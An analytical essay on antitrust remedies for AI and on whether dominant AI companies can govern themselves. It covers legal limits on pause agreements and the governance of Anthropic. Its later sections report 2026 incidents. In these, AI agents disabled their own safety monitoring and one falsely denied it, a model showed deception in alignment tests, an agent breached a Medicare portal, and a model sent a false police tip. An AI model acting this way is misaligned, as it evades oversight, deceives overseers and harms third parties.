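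A fund financed by a levy on search could not replace all of Google's payments for default placement. Evidence at the search trial showed that these came to more than $26 billion in 2021, most of it paid to Apple. But Apple can afford to maintain a browser without help. The fund could replace what Google pays independent browsers, which would have removed one of Judge Mehta's reasons for letting the payments continue. It would still shrink if people searched less, so browser makers would continue to benefit from a healthy search industry, but no longer from sending people to Google in particular. If chatbots replace much of search, governments would have to levy chatbot companies as well.

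### What the remedies would do to AI

Structural separation would affect Google most, because it operates at every level of the AI stack, from chips to distribution. Mehta's ban on exclusive deals still lets Google put Gemini on its own search page, which only separation or a strict duty to treat competitors alike would prevent. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the more useful measure is probably a rule that cloud companies cannot discriminate between customers in the price of processors or the order in which they supply them. Access to data needs a similar rule. Christian Peukert, whose argument ProMarket summarises, wants standard licensing terms for content from newspapers and forums, because otherwise only the largest AI companies will be able to buy it.

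Common carriage is a poor fit for AI models. A telephone company doesn't need to care what its customers say, but an AI developer that had to serve everyone could not turn away someone trying to build a weapon. The law could let developers refuse service for misuse, but that would give them back some of the discretion that common carriage is meant to remove.

Competitive compatibility raises a problem that Farrell has not addressed. Its closest equivalent in AI is distillation, which often breaks the terms of the company whose model is copied. The essay celebrates scraping when a newcomer does it to a giant, but Farrell objects when AI companies scrape writers. These positions are compatible if scraping is judged by whether it helps people leave a dominant firm or benefits one, but a law would need to draw that line, and a startup that scrapes novels falls on both sides of it.

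Public alternatives are easier to examine because some already exist. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights, training data and methods. Its developers excluded material from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, which answers part of Farrell's complaint about stolen work. They trained it on Alps, a publicly owned supercomputer, so they did not need Amazon, Microsoft or Google. But Alps runs on more than 10,000 Nvidia processors, so Apertus still depends on the dominant chip designer. It was also well behind the best commercial models at its release.

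The American pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation started in 2024, still relies partly on technology companies. It gives academics computing time on government machines and on services that companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, contribute. This helps researchers who could not otherwise afford computing time, but it also trains them on the companies' platforms, so Farrell and Berjon's warning about corporate money in universities applies directly.

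Public ownership therefore helps most where a government buys the machines. It helps less with chips, because there is not yet a public supplier to buy them from. A public buyer can still choose a supplier other than Nvidia. LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Finland, uses processors from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor.

### Scale, security and the race

Large networks and data centres cost less per user, and a breakup could lose that saving. *Antitrust and AI* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that opposes breakups, adds that heavy enforcement is premature because AI is growing and changing so fast. Farrell and Berjon concede the efficiency but reply that it comes with fragility and keeps out the next generation of companies. On the podcast, Farrell also doubted, without offering much of an argument, that network effects, the tendency of a service to become more useful as more people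 join, are as inescapable as gravity.

*Antitrust Interoperability Remedies*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, starts from the premise that a market can organize anything a firm can organize internally. Exchange points already get the benefits of scale without a single owner. A training run is harder to share because it needs thousands of processors working together, though several developers could take turns on one machine. Much depends on whether bigger models remain worthwhile. Chilson (2025), who told Congress that every layer of AI is competitive, noted that the market would look very different if they did not.

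Gus Hosein, a friend of Farrell's who was interviewing her, objected to forced interoperability on security grounds. He said that he keeps his accounts apart for safety, and that when governments helped design the telephone system, it ended up with surveillance built in. Farrell agreed that the problem was hard. She recalled an example that staff from Google or Facebook had raised years earlier in a working group on interoperability. Someone who has escaped a stalker needs to carry their block list from one service to the next, and a mistake could get them killed. She thinks engineers can solve this but did not say how. The same worry applies to chatbots, which may hold years of intimate conversation. Making that history easy to move to a competitor would also make it easier for a thief to copy.

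Farrell has not answered the worry that more competition would make AI more dangerous. The more close rivals a developer has, the more it gives up by delaying a release for testing, and the harder it is for the companies to agree on a pause. Antitrust law may forbid them to agree at all. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Nicholas Felstead, 2026) explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but usually condemn agreements to limit output, whatever their justification, and a joint pause looks like an agreement of that kind. The notification, verification and penalties that would make a pause credible would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

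Safety might not be a defence even if a court did weigh it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* cites other Supreme Court opinions that treat professional standards more leniently, so the law is not settled. Companies have already encountered this risk. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported a slowdown the same day. Within a week, four paying subscribers sued all four companies, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

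The proposed waiver has opponents on both sides of American politics. Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who holds Khan's former job as FTC chair, doubts that the companies are sincere in asking for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance on what the law already permits. A business lobby chose these experts, so they are not a representative sample. Still, guidance seems the sensible first step, because it could protect joint testing without permitting a cartel.

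Felstead's preferred solution, a statute requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, is closer to Farrell's politics. Obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* likewise begins with enforceable standards that apply to every company. A country could then have many competitors, all subject to the same limit. But American law would not bind a Chinese developer, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so the race would continue wherever the law did not reach.

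Farrell's remedies would also differ in their effect on the AI race. Easy switching would probably speed it up, since a developer that paused would lose its users faster. Separating cloud companies from AI developers might slow it down by cutting off the cheap computing and investment that let developers train ever larger models before they earn a profit.

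## Why she does not trust dominant firms to govern themselves

None of Farrell's remedies depends on a company's goodwill. She expects little of self-governance, meaning rules that a company or industry writes and enforces for itself, but she has not explained why in one place. Her reasons are spread across a 2020 essay, the Noema essay with Berjon and her talks. As reconstructed here, they share the premise that nobody should rely on the people who gain from a system to limit it, even though companies may sometimes restrain themselves.

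### The insider who comes home

Farrell's "The Prodigal Techbro", published in the online magazine The Conversationalist in March 2020, is about technology executives who leave their jobs, suddenly find their former employers toxic and become authorities on how to control them. In the biblical parable, the son who wasted his inheritance ends up starving in a pigsty and goes home ready to work as a servant. Farrell's executives instead move straight on to think-tank funding, book deals and TED talks, without losing status or saying whom they hurt.

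Ross Lajeunesse, Google's chief lobbyist in Asia for several years, left in 2019 and wrote that the company had changed. Farrell answered that the only change was that Google had started treating some insiders the way it already treated outsiders.

Farrell saw two harms in the careers of insiders who take the money and later use their status to become critics. People who can expect such a second career have little reason to refuse the money in the first place. The former insider also narrows the choice of remedies, because he wants to put the engineers back in charge or return to the original mission, with government doing just enough to level the playing field. She described him as "reassurance, not revolution". Farrell returned to the subject in *Story ate the world. I'm biting back*, a September 2020 Crooked Timber post about the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. She complained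 that the film crowded out the people whom the platforms had harmed and those who had wrecked their careers by speaking up.

Farrell grants that these men are mostly thoughtful and well-meaning, so her argument doesn't depend on bad intentions. But her evidence is a handful of careers, which shows who gets attention, not whether the activists she would rather hear from had better policies. Insiders can also know things that nobody else does. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave regulators and journalists thousands of internal documents that no outside campaigner could have obtained. Farrell's view allows for such cases, since she was glad that Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor, had testified to Congress. She is willing to hear insiders testify but objects to letting them judge what should be done. Her argument is therefore relevant to who should design the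 remedies, but offers little evidence about whether a company can restrain itself.

### Standards bodies and research money

After Leslie Daigle warned about consolidation in 2019, internet standards bodies started several initiatives against it. In their Noema essay, Farrell and Berjon say these "floundered" because engineers got lost in technical detail, could not separate themselves from their employers' interests, and had a professional habit of valuing simplicity and control. Standards that look voluntary are therefore often the business choices of the biggest companies, whose influence also keeps some subjects, such as search, off the agenda.

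The mechanism is plausible. The Internet Engineering Task Force treats participants as individuals rather than company delegates, but someone still has to pay for their time, and engineers can tell which proposals their employers would dislike without being told. However, Farrell and Berjon name no proposal that a large company blocked. Standards bodies also can't force anyone to adopt a standard, so they might have failed even if the engineers had been fully independent. The Global Privacy Control, which had a statute behind it, suggests that legal compulsion was missing. Farrell has not given up on these bodies. In her late 2024 talk, she urged Australian web developers to join the World Wide Web Consortium and help write its standards.

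The essay's argument against corporate funding of university research is its least well supported. It gives no evidence that such money "always comes with conditions, both spoken and unspoken". In 2020 Farrell had mentioned Google putting financial pressure on think tanks, probably referring to New America, which Google helped to fund. In 2017 New America parted with a team of monopoly researchers after their leader praised a European fine on Google, but it denied that Google was the reason.

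Unspoken conditions are hard to prove, because a study that nobody dares to propose leaves no record. Sponsorship doesn't always silence critics. Farrell attacked big tech from the main stage of a May 2025 meeting in Lisbon, where Amazon Web Services was a platinum sponsor. But a sponsor can ignore one talk, while a laboratory that relies on a company for years of salaries and computing has far more to lose.

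Farrell and Berjon's call to "stop talking about ethics" and start making demands of power is tactical advice. Farrell explained it in Lisbon at a meeting of RIPE, a forum for engineers who run networks in Europe and beyond. According to RIPE's transcript, she said that campaigners had wasted their effort pleading with companies and could no longer spend time working out who was acting in good faith. She wanted officials to enforce existing laws. She blamed a lack of safety laws for the ferry disasters and the disco fire of her teenage years in the 1980s.

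The Noema essay itself contains the best objection to her premise. The lobster fishermen Elinor Ostrom described profit from the fishery and still protect it from overfishing. But they would suffer first if the lobsters ran out, and they can watch one another's boats. A company has much weaker reasons for restraint if its product mainly harms other people and its competitors can't see what it is doing. So her premise is reasonable for dominant companies but doesn't hold for everyone who profits from something. AI developers fall somewhere in between, because a catastrophe would harm them too.

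### Five questions about power

Farrell's positive test for power is a list of five questions. She had used them in Australia before she put them on a slide in Lisbon for *Let's rewild the internet* (2025). She credits them to Tony Benn, the left-wing Labour politician who sat in the British parliament for half a century. In *Tony Benn's Five Questions for the Powerful*, the blogger pragdave (2014) traces them to a Commons speech in 2001. This was probably the speech Benn gave on 22 March, when members paid tribute to him in the debate recorded in UK Parliament's *Election of a Speaker*. In Benn's own version, printed in The Independent's *Parliament must listen to the people outside*, he asked how power is "exercised". Farrell's slide has "use", as does The Nation's *Tony Benn and the Five Essential Questions of Democracy*, so she may have learned the questions from a later retelling.

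Benn meant the questions for companies as well as governments. His examples of powerful people were "Adolf Hitler, Joe Stalin or Bill Gates". In the speech he also complained about the unelected power of Brussels. Corbett, in *Benn's five questions*, answered on behalf of the European Commission that elected members of the European Parliament can dismiss it by a vote of no confidence. That vote needs a two-thirds majority, so a power of removal can exist and still be difficult to use.

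In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. Farrell has not put Benn's questions to the company, so the answers below apply her test but are not her verdict. The details of the voting structure come from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Question | Answer for Anthropic |
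|---|---|
| What power have you got? | It makes some of the strongest AI models and decides who may use them, and for what |
| Where did you get it from? | Its staff's work, investors' money and customers' payments; the founders' votes come from a special share that the company creates |
| In whose interests do you use it? | As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose |
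| To whom are you accountable? | A trust that elects most of the board, and seven co-founders with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else |
| How do we get rid of you? | The public can't; the founders lose control if fewer than three remain in their holding company for 90 days |

The most unusual part of Anthropic's governance is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so people without a direct financial stake choose most of the directors who oversee the chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to pick the whole board. Farrell told the Australian developers that "one fucking guy" runs each platform, and Anthropic, with seven founders and a trust, is an improvement by that standard.

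The trust may be weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he thinks resembles "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The public cannot choose the trustees either. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, sitting trustees elected their successors. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but they can do so without losing their votes. The pledge therefore weakens their financial motive but does not reduce the power Benn asked about.

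Giving ordinary shareholders more votes would make the founders easier to remove, but this would mostly benefit people who want a higher share price. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns. So it matters a great deal who "we" refers to in Benn's last question. Customers can leave and voters can press for laws, but neither group can dismiss the board.

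Timo Hilbrink, who spoke after Farrell in Lisbon, described a company that gives outsiders more power. Customers of an older Dutch internet provider started the company, Freedom Internet, in 2019 after the telecoms group KPN decided to close the provider's brand. A non-profit foundation can veto changes to Freedom's core principles. The digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom owns the company's main web address and can take it back if the company misbehaves. More than 3,000 people lent Freedom 2.5 million euros within four days. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has raised $141 billion, and nobody knows whether investors would provide that much on terms like Freedom's.

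### Whether AI companies keep their promises

No comment by Farrell on Anthropic's filing, or on any of the 2026 events below, has turned up.

People who defend company self-governance argue that developers see a model's faults first and can act on them in days, while a legislature needs years. Their best example is from September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters covered the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), after The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing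 releases.

OpenAI held back a product while racing its competitors, which is evidence that companies can restrain themselves. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only weeks later, in November. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could relax the standard next time.

AI companies can make safety promises that are too vague to break. On 9 November, OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which they promise outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

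The companies' incident reports are more concrete, and few industries volunteer anything so embarrassing. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Days later it described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

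But the people affected often heard late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Such delays could come from slow detection or from concealment. Either way, the company decides when to tell people unless a law sets a deadline. European data protection law already gives companies 72 hours after they discover a personal data breach to notify the regulator.

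### Whether outsiders can check

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, got access to Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said it understated the acceleration.

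This supports both sides. Anthropic let in an outsider, METR, which published an unwelcome finding, but Anthropic's August report shows why a company's own account is not enough. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As the policy allows, it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The timing doesn't prove that METR caused the announcement.

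Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, because publishing ways to make faster progress would intensify the race between developers. But a company that only wanted to protect a commercial secret would give the same reason. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of material they can't see. A public regulator could read it in confidence, as bank supervisors read banks' accounts, and unlike METR it would not need an invitation.

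Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, but said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

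Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right without seeing the messages. If OpenAI is right, it still decided for itself what its staff could tell an evaluator. If the researchers are right, it punished them for helping with the kind of outside check that makes its promises believable. A legally protected channel between staff and approved evaluators would help in both cases, because employees would know in advance what they could say. Although the three researchers are insiders, they look less like Farrell's prodigals than like the people she said the prodigals crowd out, who speak up and lose their jobs.

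### Whether the laws they propose would entrench them

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for binding laws to regulate the leading developers, though he opposes a general pause. He wants the laws to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and to let the government block risky training. He would also make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

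Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will take in evaluators on its own but wants the other measures to apply across the industry. Anthropic thereby concedes much of Farrell's premise, because it admits that a company profiting from the race can't be expected to slow down by itself.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. His charge is plausible for some of the measures. Testing and paperwork cost a small developer proportionately more than Anthropic, which has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's account. The power to block training could also stop a newcomer just as it caught up. The waiting period would instead delay the developers with the strongest models, giving those behind them time to catch up. Whether the law entrenched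 anyone would depend mostly on which companies it covered and who paid for the tests.

Farrell's 2020 essay predicted that insiders would ask for modest rules and leave the structure of the industry alone. Amodei's plan does leave that structure alone, because none of its measures changes who owns the companies or the computing they use. Its rules aren't modest, though, since a government veto over training is far more than a small change to incentives. Amodei's interest in the outcome and Sacks's interest in opposing the plan are both reasons to read it closely, but their motives don't show whether a particular clause would keep competitors out. Legislators could reduce that risk by exempting small developers, paying for the evaluations from public funds and keeping the power to change the thresholds without the companies' consent.
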